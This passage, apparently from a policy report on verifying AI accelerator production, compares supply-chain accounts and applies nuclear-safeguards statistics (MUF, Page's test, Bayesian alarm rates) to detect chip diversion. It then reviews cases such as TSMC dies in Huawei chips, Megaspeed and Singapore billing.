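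Taiwan follows international guidelines that treat Nvidia's sale as an American export, so it leaves the markup out of its GDP. The United States doesn't count the markup either, so it is missing from the sum of all countries' GDP. The two countries' accounts don't match even though each statistical agency follows its own rules.

Epoch AI estimates that the omission lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, when the latest quarterly estimate of growth was 1.5 percent. The missing value averaged about $30 billion a quarter in 2025. At $30,000 per chip, a verifier who mistook it for hidden trade would be looking for about a million accelerators every quarter. The size of the gap is less certain than its cause, because neither Epoch AI nor the BEA can observe the transactions. Epoch AI instead used Nvidia's US operating income as a proxy for the missing value.

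Gross domestic income, a second way of measuring output, could have exposed the missing exports but didn't. It adds up wages, profits and taxes, so it includes Nvidia's profits. If the missing exports were the only error, it would be higher than GDP. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower, because other errors, such as income people don't report to the tax authorities, were larger and had the opposite effect. Comparing two independent totals is a weak check when each contains errors larger than the one a verifier wants to find.

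Trade statistics can also count the same chip more than once. American companies import foreign-made GPUs, send them to countries such as Mexico for assembly into servers, and import the servers at a much higher value. A verifier using customs totals would therefore count two imports and one export for a single GPU. US exports of computers and related equipment rose from around $50 billion a year in 2023 to more than $150 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to such re-exports.

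The GDP gap grows with Nvidia's profits, so waiting won't close it. International guidelines issued in 2025 call even more clearly for counting such sales as exports, but the BEA took five years to adopt the previous update.

### How large each error is

The table gives each error as a percentage of the amount it distorts. It assumes 20 percent growth per quarter where growth matters, and uses the companies' actual figures for inventory, receivables, exchange rates and write-downs. The errors for prices and yields are the ones used earlier for foundry revenue.

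| Source of mismatch | One quarter | One year | What happens over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's 25-day offset, uncorrected | 4–5% | 4–5% | Lasts while sales grow, but can be calculated |
| 10-week wafer lag, uncorrected | 15% | 15% | Lasts while sales grow, but can be calculated |
| Wafer lag of 8 or 14 weeks instead of 10 | 3–6% | 3–6% | Lasts while sales grow |
| 35% of Nvidia's quarterly sales in October | 7.5% | 2.4% | Cancels |
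| Three days of late deliveries | 3.3% | 1.1% | Cancels |
| Change in TSMC's inventory | 6% | 1% | Mostly cancels |
| Using TSMC's receipts instead of its sales | 7% | 3% | Partly cancels |
| Taiwan dollar converted at an old rate | 4% | 4% | May reverse, and is avoidable |
| Nvidia's inventory write-downs | 2% | 5% | Reverse if the goods are sold |
| Wafer price | 5% | 5% | Persists |
| Die yield | 10% | 10% | Persists |
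| HBM included in foundry revenue | 145% | 145% | Persists until the contract changes |
| Design value missing from US exports | 100% | 100% | Persists until the rules change |

These percentages can't be added directly, because some apply to wafers, some to revenue and some to costs. A verifier also wouldn't face all of them in one comparison. TSMC's invoices, for example, would remove the errors in wafer prices and exchange rates but not the lag.

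Comparing accounts over a longer period reduces the relative effect of late deliveries, which stay the same size while total sales accumulate, but not that of a 5 percent price error, which grows with the total. A single diversion of 100,000 accelerators also shrinks, from 3 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the October quarter to 1 percent for the four quarters. Annual totals therefore make a hidden program easier to see only if it keeps taking chips every quarter. For a single diversion, checking whether the gap reverses is more useful, because only late accelerators eventually reach a customer's accounts.

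## Deciding whether a mismatch is too large to be innocent

Several of these errors usually affect the same comparison, so a verifier has to combine them before judging a mismatch. With a Monte Carlo simulation like Epoch AI's, the verifier can calculate the residual in each draw if the declaration were true. If 30 percent of the draws give a residual at least as large as the observed one, the mismatch is ordinary. If only 1 percent do, either something unusual has happened or one of the ranges is wrong.

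### What Epoch AI's simulation shows about 2025

Epoch AI used its simulation to check whether the four chip designers it tracks could have used all the CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025. According to its *FAQ*, the designers' estimated demand exceeded supply in about 0 percent of the draws for CoWoS and about 5 percent for HBM. Those HBM draws must contain errors, because nobody can use more HBM than exists. Since demand so rarely exceeded supply, the four designers probably didn't use all of either.

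Innocent buyers account for some of the residual, so a residual above zero isn't evidence of undeclared production. Suppose chip designers that the agreement exempts bought $3 billion of HBM in 2025. Only $500 million of the $3.5 billion residual would then need an explanation.

The 5 percent result gives a rough idea of whether $500 million is a large gap. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), 5 percent of values lie more than 1.65 standard deviations below the average. If Epoch AI's results follow such a curve, the standard deviation of the HBM residual is $3.5 billion ÷ 1.65, or about $2.1 billion. An unexplained $500 million is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so honest accounts would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time.

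Estimates for single quarters are much less reliable because they depend on when companies used their components. For example, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia bought 30 percent of its year-end stock of HBM in the third quarter of 2025 and 70 percent in the fourth. Assuming an even split instead moves about $285 million of HBM into the third quarter and raises the fourth-quarter residual from $340 million to $625 million, but leaves the annual residual unchanged.

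Even the annual result depends on how the simulation treats related errors. In an earlier version of this analysis, Epoch AI drew each input independently, so errors in different inputs often canceled out, which real errors may not do. Suppose the $31.5 billion of HBM that the four designers used was split equally between two types, and the price estimate for each has a typical error of 10 percent. If the two errors are independent, the total has a typical error of $2.2 billion, and demand exceeds the $35 billion supply in about 6 percent of draws. If an analyst misjudged both prices in the same direction, the typical error rises to $3.2 billion, and demand exceeds supply in about 13 percent of draws.

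The estimate also depends on the choice of model. The earlier version put the four designers' share of CoWoS at over 90 percent, compared with 87 percent in the later one. The two versions treat inventory differently and measure supply over slightly different periods. A change of three percentage points is about 19,000 wafers, enough for 250,000 B200s, even though actual production was the same.

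### From a residual to a number of accelerators

A residual of ten percent of the 2025 HBM market would be $3.5 billion. At an assumed $12 per gigabyte, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 cost $3,456, so the residual would cover the memory for about one million B300s. The table gives results for other prices and amounts of memory per accelerator.

| Price per gigabyte | H200 (141 GB) | B200 (192 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
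|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 2.1 million | 1.5 million | 1.0 million |
| $15 | 1.7 million | 1.2 million | 0.8 million |
| $18 | 1.4 million | 1.0 million | 0.7 million |

These figures assume that every package works. If only 83 percent do, the one million B300s become about 840,000.

The price also affects the residual itself, which is a larger problem that the table doesn't show. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 implies about $15 per gigabyte. If the true price was $12 for all HBM, the known accelerators used $25.2 billion of it, a fifth less than Epoch AI estimated. The residual would then be $9.8 billion, enough for 2.8 million B300s. At $18, the four designers would have used more HBM than the whole market supplied. A verifier who changes the price only in the last step will therefore make the answer look much more certain than it is.

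Prices may soon become harder to estimate. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reports that prices for HBM3E, the generation in the B300, are almost flat in 2026. But TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that HBM demand will more than double in 2026 and that prices will rise sharply in 2027. If the market doubles in value and the percentage error stays the same, the uncertainty in the residual doubles to more than $4 billion.

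### How nuclear inspectors set a threshold

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare two kinds of figures that correspond closely to the counterparty and stock equations.

When one site sends material to another, the shipper/receiver difference is:

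*SRD* = amount the shipper states − amount the receiver measures

If the shipper states 100 kilograms and the receiver measures 95, the difference is 5 kilograms. In the chip supply chain, the shipper might be a memory maker and the receiver a vendor. If the two figures have independent errors, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

Within one site, inspectors calculate material unaccounted for (MUF):

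*MUF* = (*S*₀ + *X* − *Y*) − *S*₁

*S*₀ is the opening stock, *X* is everything added, *Y* is everything removed and *S*₁ is the closing stock the site finds when it takes inventory. The part in brackets is the closing stock the records imply.

The IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero at sites that handle countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, so any other result points to a problem. At sites that process powders or liquids, it expects some discrepancy because no measurement is exact. Accelerators are countable, so a verifier with serial numbers could expect the count to balance exactly. But published accounts report only amounts of money, so a verifier who relies on them has to expect some discrepancy, as the IAEA does with powders.

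Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives the standard error of MUF. For a site with one stream in, one stream out and one stock, the formula is:

*σ*² = (*aX*)² + (*bY*)² + (*cS*₀)² + (*cS*₁)² − 2*s*²*S*₀*S*₁

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the percentage errors in additions, removals and stock, and *s* is the part of *c* that stays the same from one stocktaking to the next. The last term appears because a scale that reads 5 percent too high does so at both stocktakings, and most of that error cancels when inspectors subtract one stock from the other.

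A vendor might start the year with enough HBM for 200,000 accelerators, buy enough for another 1 million, ship 900,000 accelerators and report having enough left for 200,000 at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is then enough memory for 100,000 accelerators. If the figures for purchases and shipments are each accurate to 2 percent, and any error in the stock is the same at both stocktakings and so cancels out, the standard error is about 27,000 accelerators. The MUF is 3.7 times that and would be very hard to explain innocently. With errors of 5 percent, the standard error is 67,000, and the same MUF could easily be an honest discrepancy.

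Inspectors then choose how many standard errors to tolerate. Burr, Bonner and colleagues explain in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that systems usually raise an alarm at two to three. For a test that looks only for losses, a threshold of 1.65 standard errors gives a false alarm in 5 percent of honest cases. A loss has to be at least 3.3 standard errors for that test to detect it 95 percent of the time. The test would miss half of all losses of exactly 1.65 standard errors, because random errors would push the measured loss below the threshold.

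The next table applies these rules to the 2025 HBM residual, with a standard error of $2.1 billion and $3,500 of HBM per B200. It assumes the verifier already knows how much HBM innocent buyers took.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms in honest cases | Chance of detecting 100,000 hidden B200s | Chance of detecting 1 million | Hidden B200s needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 standard errors ($3.5 billion) | 5% | 7% | 50% | 2.0 million |
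| 2.33 standard errors ($5.0 billion) | 1% | 1.5% | 25% | 2.4 million |
| 3 standard errors ($6.4 billion) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 9% | 2.8 million |

A program of 100,000 B200s would barely change the chance of an alarm, whichever threshold the verifier chose. The IAEA calls exploiting this kind of uncertainty "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The cheater takes the material, keeps accurate records and relies on the standard error being large enough to hide the loss.

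Nuclear plants measure their material far more precisely than this. The IAEA expects an error of 0.2 percent of the material at uranium enrichment plants and 1 percent at plutonium reprocessing plants, while $2.1 billion is 6 percent of the 2025 HBM market. Yet the IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant amount, and Burr and colleagues warn that large plants usually can't achieve a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of that size over a year. The standard error would have to be below 2.4 kilograms, and a plant with a 1 percent error would exceed that once it processed about 240 kilograms between stocktakings.

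A verifier of chip production would also have to estimate the standard error from a short history, since Epoch AI's component data cover only eight quarters. Burr and colleagues calculate how much a short history raises the alarm threshold if inspectors want to be 99 percent sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5 percent. With ten past observations, the threshold must be 3.74 standard deviations above the average instead of 1.65. With 30, it must be 2.52.

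### Small losses that continue for years

A vendor that hides a few accelerators every quarter may never exceed a quarterly threshold. Inspectors can look for such losses by adding up MUF over several periods. After *n* periods, the total loss is *n* times as large as in one period, but the random error is only √*n* times as large because random errors partly cancel.

Suppose a vendor hides 25,000 accelerators a quarter and the random error in each quarter's count is also 25,000. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, a test of one quarter has a 26 percent chance of detecting the hidden accelerators. After four quarters, the hidden total is 100,000 and the error is 50,000, which raises the chance to 64 percent. After 11 quarters it reaches 95 percent.

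This works only if the errors are random. If the verifier assumes that 1 million accelerators a quarter need 2.5 percent less HBM than they really do, an honest vendor will appear to lose enough memory for 25,000 accelerators every quarter. The running total will look exactly like the cheat's. The IAEA calls this a systematic error and notes that repeating a measurement doesn't reduce it. With a systematic error *s* and a random error *r* in each period, the error in the running total is:

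√(*nr*² + *n*²*s*²)

The second term grows as fast as the loss. If *s* is also 25,000 accelerators, chance error could often produce a running total as large as the one observed, and the chance of detection stays below 26 percent no matter how long the verifier waits. Most errors in wafer prices, yields and memory prices grow this way.

A verifier could subtract the average mismatch of past quarters and look only for changes. This would remove a constant bias, but it would also hide undeclared production that had been running at the same rate since the first of those quarters.

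A more flexible running total is Page's test, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Page’s trend test* defines as:

*P*ᵢ = max(0, *P*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

*P*ᵢ is the running total after period *i*, and *y*ᵢ is that period's mismatch in standard errors. The allowance *k* is normally half the loss that inspectors want to detect. They raise an alarm when *P* exceeds a limit *h*, which they set to give an acceptable false alarm rate. Because *P* can't fall below zero, a surplus in one year can't offset a loss in the next.

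With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3, seven quarterly mismatches of 0.2, −0.4, 1.2, 0.9, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3 standard errors raise an alarm, even though none of them reaches 1.65. The running total stays at zero for two quarters, then rises to 0.7, 1.1, 2.1, 2.7 and finally 3.5, which exceeds *h*. A small *k* is better for detecting slow losses and a large *k* for sudden ones, so inspectors may run both versions at once.

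Checking more often doesn't necessarily help. According to Sandia National Laboratories, Avenhaus and Jaech found in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* that the best test for a slow loss whose pattern is unknown uses the total for the whole accounting period and ignores the results for shorter periods within it.

If a vendor hides 25,000 accelerators every quarter, one annual test with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 64 percent chance of detecting the loss. A verifier who tests every quarter has to raise each threshold to 2.24 standard errors to keep the false alarm rate for the year at 5 percent, and the four tests together then have a 37 percent chance. But if the vendor diverts all 100,000 accelerators in a single quarter, the quarterly tests have a 96 percent chance of detecting it, while the annual test still has a 64 percent chance. A verifier who didn't know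 which the vendor would do would want to run both kinds of test, with a slightly higher threshold for each to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent.

### How many alarms would be false

A 5 percent false alarm rate doesn't mean that 95 percent of alarms are real. That also depends on how common cheating is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is:

*pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

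Here *p* is the prior probability of cheating, *d* is the chance that the test detects it and *f* is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a verifier makes 1,000 comparisons and 10 of them involve cheating, so *p* is 1 percent. If the test detects 95 percent of cheating and has a 5 percent false alarm rate, it raises an alarm, on average, in 9.5 of the 10 cheating cases and 49.5 of the 990 honest ones. About 84 percent of those 59 alarms are false.

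That example assumes hidden programs of 2 million B200s. The table compares them with programs of 100,000, using the chances of detection for the 2025 HBM residual.

| Hidden B200s in each cheating case | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 2 million | 1% | 8.3 | 9.9 | 46% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0.7 | 49.5 | 1.4% |
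| 100,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

For the smaller programs, an alarm raises the estimated chance of cheating from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent, so the verifier learns almost nothing. A stricter threshold leads to fewer inquiries but misses nearly all the cheating.

The size of the mismatch provides more information than the alarm alone. If the only alternative to honesty is a loss of 3.3 standard errors, a mismatch of 1.65 standard errors is equally likely whether the vendor is honest or cheating, so the chance of cheating stays at 1 percent. A mismatch of 3.3 is about 230 times as likely if the vendor is cheating, which raises the chance to about 70 percent. These odds depend heavily on the assumption that errors follow a normal curve. Real accounts probably produce extreme values more often than that curve predicts, for example when a company changes a contract or reclassifies a customer.

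Other evidence can also change the starting odds. If a whistleblower's report had already raised the chance of cheating to 20 percent, an alarm from the test that detects 95 percent of cheating would raise it to 83 percent. The same comparison is therefore much more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for screening every company.

### What an alarm justifies

A 16 percent chance of cheating is too low to justify sanctions but high enough to justify asking for records. The verifier should first repeat the calculation with the correct fiscal dates, exchange rates and customer definitions, then ask both companies for a list of the deliveries between them. The IAEA already does something similar with nuclear shipments. It matches them with receipts and sends states a statement twice a year, asking for more information where necessary.

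Late deliveries should appear in the next quarter's accounts, but someone has to inspect any chips that a company says it scrapped or wrote off. The IAEA calls such unverified entries "MUF tuners", because a plant can use discards, waste or corrections to bring its material unaccounted for (MUF) to whatever value it wants.

A second alarm from different evidence would justify a more intrusive response, such as visiting a warehouse or packaging plant. If a separate test also has a 95 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, alarms from both tests raise the chance of cheating from 1 percent to 78 percent. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but an HBM alarm and a CoWoS alarm may not be, because one wrong estimate of packaging yield could set off both.

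The verifier also has to set the threshold before seeing the results, as the IAEA does. Otherwise, a government could choose a threshold that incriminates a rival or clears an ally. The verifier has to keep a record of false alarms too. The IAEA warns against discarding unusual values without a clear explanation, because this makes ordinary variation look smaller than it is. A verifier that deleted large mismatches from its records would set the next threshold too low and accuse more honest companies.

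## What past mismatches turned out to be

In the largest known chip diversions, the first clue came from a teardown, a tip-off or a government inquiry, not from a gap between two companies' published accounts. Published accounts have led to at least one prominent false alarm, in late 2025, over Nvidia's unsold stock and the bills its customers had not yet paid. Older systems compare two parties' reports of chemicals, oil payments and foreign trade, and most of the mismatches they find have innocent explanations.

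### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

US export rules have restricted TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In fall 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. According to The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In November, the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping 7-nanometer and more advanced chips that could be used for AI to China (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025).

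The teardown showed where one die came from, but estimates of the total came from other sources. Government officials told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) estimates 2.9 million dies, from about $500 million of wafers that Huawei bought through Sophgo. That would be enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two.

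Every Huawei 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others acquired reportedly contained TSMC dies. Such samples are good evidence of the share of chips that contain TSMC dies. If ten chips chosen at random all contain them, an inspector can be 95 percent confident that at least 74 percent of all such chips do. But the sample doesn't show how many chips Huawei had, because the result would look the same for a hundred thousand chips or a million.

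TSMC's accounts could hardly have revealed the $500 million in sales. The 7-nanometer family brought in 17 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2024, or about $13 billion, so the sales were less than 4 percent of one year's revenue at that node. Spread evenly over the year, they would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the node's share of wafer revenue in each quarter. TSMC rounds that share to a whole percent, and it fell from 19 to 14 percent during 2024 as sales of newer chips grew.

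The accounts could also have been accurate. TSMC made the wafers and sold them to Sophgo, so TSMC's production, TSMC's revenue and Sophgo's purchases could all have matched. Sophgo's stock equation should have failed, because it had bought millions of dies without selling a matching number of its own products. But Sophgo is a private company, so outsiders couldn't check this.

Epoch AI's component model wouldn't have helped either, because it tracks only 3- and 5-nanometer wafers and the Ascend uses 7-nanometer dies. Memory was a better clue, since HBM bought for Huawei may explain much of the model's unusually large residual in late 2024. The estimated quantities also match quite well, as the 2.9 million dies would make 1.45 million 910Cs and the 13 million stacks of HBM that China is thought to have obtained would be enough for 1.6 million. However, SemiAnalysis made both estimates after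 the teardown, and Huawei also had dies from SMIC, China's largest foundry.

TSMC wrote in its next annual report that its role in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). In November 2026, a new US rule responded to a related weakness by barring foundries from relying on a customer's own specifications to judge a chip's performance, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to some Chinese designers (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026).

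Published revenue came closest to exposing a diversion in the case of CoAsia Electronics, the distributor that sent Samsung's HBM toward China inside cheap chips. Patel and colleagues cited the jump in its early 2025 revenue as evidence of the trade. But they had already disclosed the scheme privately in late January, and companies listed in Taiwan don't publish January revenue until February, so the figures probably confirmed what they already suspected.

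### Megaspeed's missing accelerators

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out accelerators in Southeast Asian data centers. Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 accelerators, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values the difference of about 50,000 accelerators at about $1.7 billion.

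Random counting errors are very unlikely to explain the gap. If each count had an independent error of 5 percent, the standard error of the difference would be about 8,000 accelerators, a sixth of the gap. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. The customs data combine two countries, so an accelerator that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could be counted twice. The data would also include equipment in warehouses or in transit, which a catalog of running servers might omit. MEXC reports that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell accelerators at the data centers, although more than half of the imports were Blackwells. Nvidia replied that warehouse checks showed nothing had gone to China.

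The comparison also didn't start the investigation. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). US officials inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian site late that year, and Tom's Hardware reports that what they found increased their concern. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month.

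By early December 2026, nobody had publicly established where the 50,000 accelerators were, or whether they were missing. The US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. Singapore's police had found insufficient evidence in February that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense. Malaysia was checking whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported imported hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In late November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred.

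Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory all its accelerators. Unlike customs totals, a count by serial number matched against Nvidia's shipping records could settle the question.

Nvidia's published accounts would have been little use here, because the $4.6 billion is about 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue for the three fiscal years to January 2026. Some of the hardware reached Megaspeed through Aivres Systems, a US server company, so Nvidia's direct customer for those accelerators was Aivres. The mismatch became visible because somebody compared one buyer's imports with the equipment at that buyer's own sites, and the gap was 37 percent of the total.

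### Sales billed to Singapore

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion of revenue, 18 percent of the total, to customers billed in Singapore. That would buy far more chips than Singapore's own data centers could plausibly use, and some American politicians and commentators suspected that the chips were going to China. Nvidia explained in the same report that customers used Singapore offices to centralize their invoices, and that shipments to Singapore were less than 2 percent of its revenue. Singapore's government put the figure at less than 1 percent.

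In August 2025, Nvidia said that over 99 percent of the data center computing revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter was for customers based in the United States. This explanation comes from the company under suspicion, but the government's statement supports the part about shipments. Invoices and delivery records could confirm or refute the rest. Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, which removes this false alarm but creates a similar one for Taiwan, as described earlier.

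Smuggling through Singapore was also a real concern, but on a much smaller scale. Acting on an anonymous tip, Singapore police arrested three people in early 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers, equal to 1.6 percent of the revenue billed there. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that Dell and Supermicro servers that may have contained Nvidia chips went to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia. Prosecutors charged four firms in July 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a fifth person received 41 charges in November 2026 over 917 servers, which would have held about 7,300 accelerators if each had eight.

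These sales may not have appeared in Nvidia's Singapore figure, because Nvidia sold the chips to server makers, which then sold the servers to Singapore. A verifier who saw the $23.7 billion figure and correctly suspected smuggling through Singapore could still have been looking at the wrong sales.

Trade statistics gave a somewhat better warning about Malaysia. Taiwanese figures show $2.74 billion of GPU exports to Malaysia in April 2025, bringing the four-month total to $6.45 billion, already 32 percent more than in all of 2024. Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* reports that the rise drew attention to the country's role in the supply chain. But Malaysia was also building large data centers, so no one could tell from the total which chips were legitimate purchases and which were on their way to China.

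### What the smuggling estimates rest on

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain and the other on the sellers that offer smuggled chips in China.

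The first calculation depends mostly on two cases:

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Customs data compared with Nvidia's site visits |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 | Indictments, a plea deal and press reports |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 | |

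Only the Megaspeed figure comes from comparing two sets of records, and neither was a company account. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. They argue in the indictment, with reasoning similar to the stock equation, that the front company couldn't have stored or used all the servers it was buying. But they knew which company to examine and how much it had ordered. Supermicro's accounts would have recorded real revenue from a real customer.

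The same happened on a smaller scale at Lenovo. A buyer using a company called Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo called it "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. The order was less than 1 percent of the $17.7 billion that Lenovo's infrastructure business earned in 2025, and the accounts were correct as far as Lenovo knew.

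Epoch AI then has to estimate the amount of undetected smuggling. Its median estimate of the detection rate is about 25 percent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this rate. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, a detection rate of 80 percent would imply a total of 250,000, while a rate of 10 percent would imply 2 million. Epoch AI also allows for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and it gives Megaspeed a range that starts at zero.

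The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers and generally 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. At 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which are near the middle of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, the sellers would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through such sellers, which would bring the total to about 146,000.

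That is close to the median of 140,000 chips for 2024 in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The agreement is weak evidence, though, because Epoch AI took these ranges from CNAS's work. CNAS based its estimate on news reports and online listings. It found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and warned that these data were patchy and likely unreliable.

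Epoch AI's two calculations agree somewhat more closely than they might have. The first gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000, and their ranges overlap widely. Some of the same chips may appear in both, so the two calculations are not fully independent.

Nvidia's accounts can't narrow the range around Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. At $35,000 each, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's combined revenue for fiscal 2025 and 2026. The sales are already in the accounts, under the names of the companies that bought the chips legally. Smugglers diverted the chips after the sale, so foundry, memory and vendor figures would all still match.

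Searching trade records for individual shipments finds real cases but misses most of the volume. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

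Culper Research, a short seller that profits when a company's share price falls, made a much larger claim in May 2026. According to Benzinga, it alleged that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, or over $30 billion. That figure may measure something other than smuggling, because Chinese companies can legally rent accelerators abroad under US rules. Epoch AI leaves those accelerators out. A verifier would need to know both where the accelerators were and who was paying to use them.

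### The claims that Nvidia's accounts showed fraud

In November 2025, a widely shared Substack essay by Shanaka Anslem Perera claimed that Nvidia's latest accounts pointed to a huge fraud. Customers owed Nvidia $33.4 billion, 89 percent more than a year earlier, and were taking 53 days to pay instead of 46. Inventory had also risen 32 percent in three months, although Nvidia described demand as very strong. The essay suggested that customers weren't really paying and that chips were going unsold.

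Nvidia replied in a memo to financial analysts, which the press soon obtained. It rejected comparisons with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and said it didn't use special-purpose entities to hide debt and inflate revenue. It also argued that growing inventory doesn't necessarily mean weak demand.

The first claim is easy to test. The average payment time is roughly what customers owe divided by the quarter's revenue, multiplied by 91 days:

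| Quarter ending | Owed by customers | Revenue | Days of sales owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $17.7 billion | $35.1 billion | 46 |
| January 2025 | $23.1 billion | $39.3 billion | 53 |
| October 2025 | $33.4 billion | $57.0 billion | 53 |

The essay's comparison was accurate for October 2024, but the ratio had already reached 53 days by January 2025 and was the same that October. Most of the increase in unpaid bills came from higher sales.

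Later accounts provided a stronger test. Over the next two quarters Nvidia reported $149.7 billion of revenue, while the amount customers owed rose by $7.3 billion, to $40.7 billion. Nvidia must therefore have collected roughly $142 billion, more than four times what customers had owed in October. The ratio fell to 45 days in April 2026. It rose to 60 in July, when Nvidia had given some large customers longer to pay, so an increase larger than the one in the essay can also have an ordinary explanation.

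The inventory claim didn't hold up either. Nvidia's cost of revenue in those two quarters was $37.5 billion, nearly twice the $19.8 billion of inventory it held in October. Revenue kept growing and reached $115.8 billion a year after the quarter in the essay. Some products may have sold poorly, but the buildup was consistent with Nvidia preparing for higher sales.

These figures don't answer every concern about Nvidia's finances, especially its growing investments in customers. The alleged fraud would also have produced the opposite mismatch from undeclared production, because a vendor that invents sales reports more accelerators than its suppliers' components could make, not fewer. SK hynix's disclosure of its 2025 sales to a single customer, probably Nvidia, is therefore useful evidence against invented sales on a very large scale. The essay relied on ratios from one company's accounts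 and didn't compare those accounts with suppliers' sales.

### Chemical declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to declare each year how much of certain chemicals they imported from and exported to each country. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, compares the importer's figure with the exporter's. It treats a difference as a discrepancy only if it exceeds a threshold. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the ones industry uses in the largest quantities, the threshold is 30 tonnes.

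Mismatches have persisted despite this allowance. One country may take its figures from customs records and the other from companies. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the two countries can record it in different years. Countries have also disagreed about whether goods passing through a free port count as imports, and some fail to declare. They may also measure mixtures differently. If one country declares all 300 tonnes of an 85 percent solution and the other declares only the 255 tonnes of pure chemical, the 45-tonne difference exceeds the threshold.

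In 2008, the members adopted guidelines that define imports and exports as physical movements across a border and exclude goods in transit. A chip agreement would need a similar rule, because chips billed to Singapore but shipped to the United States could otherwise appear in three countries' declarations.

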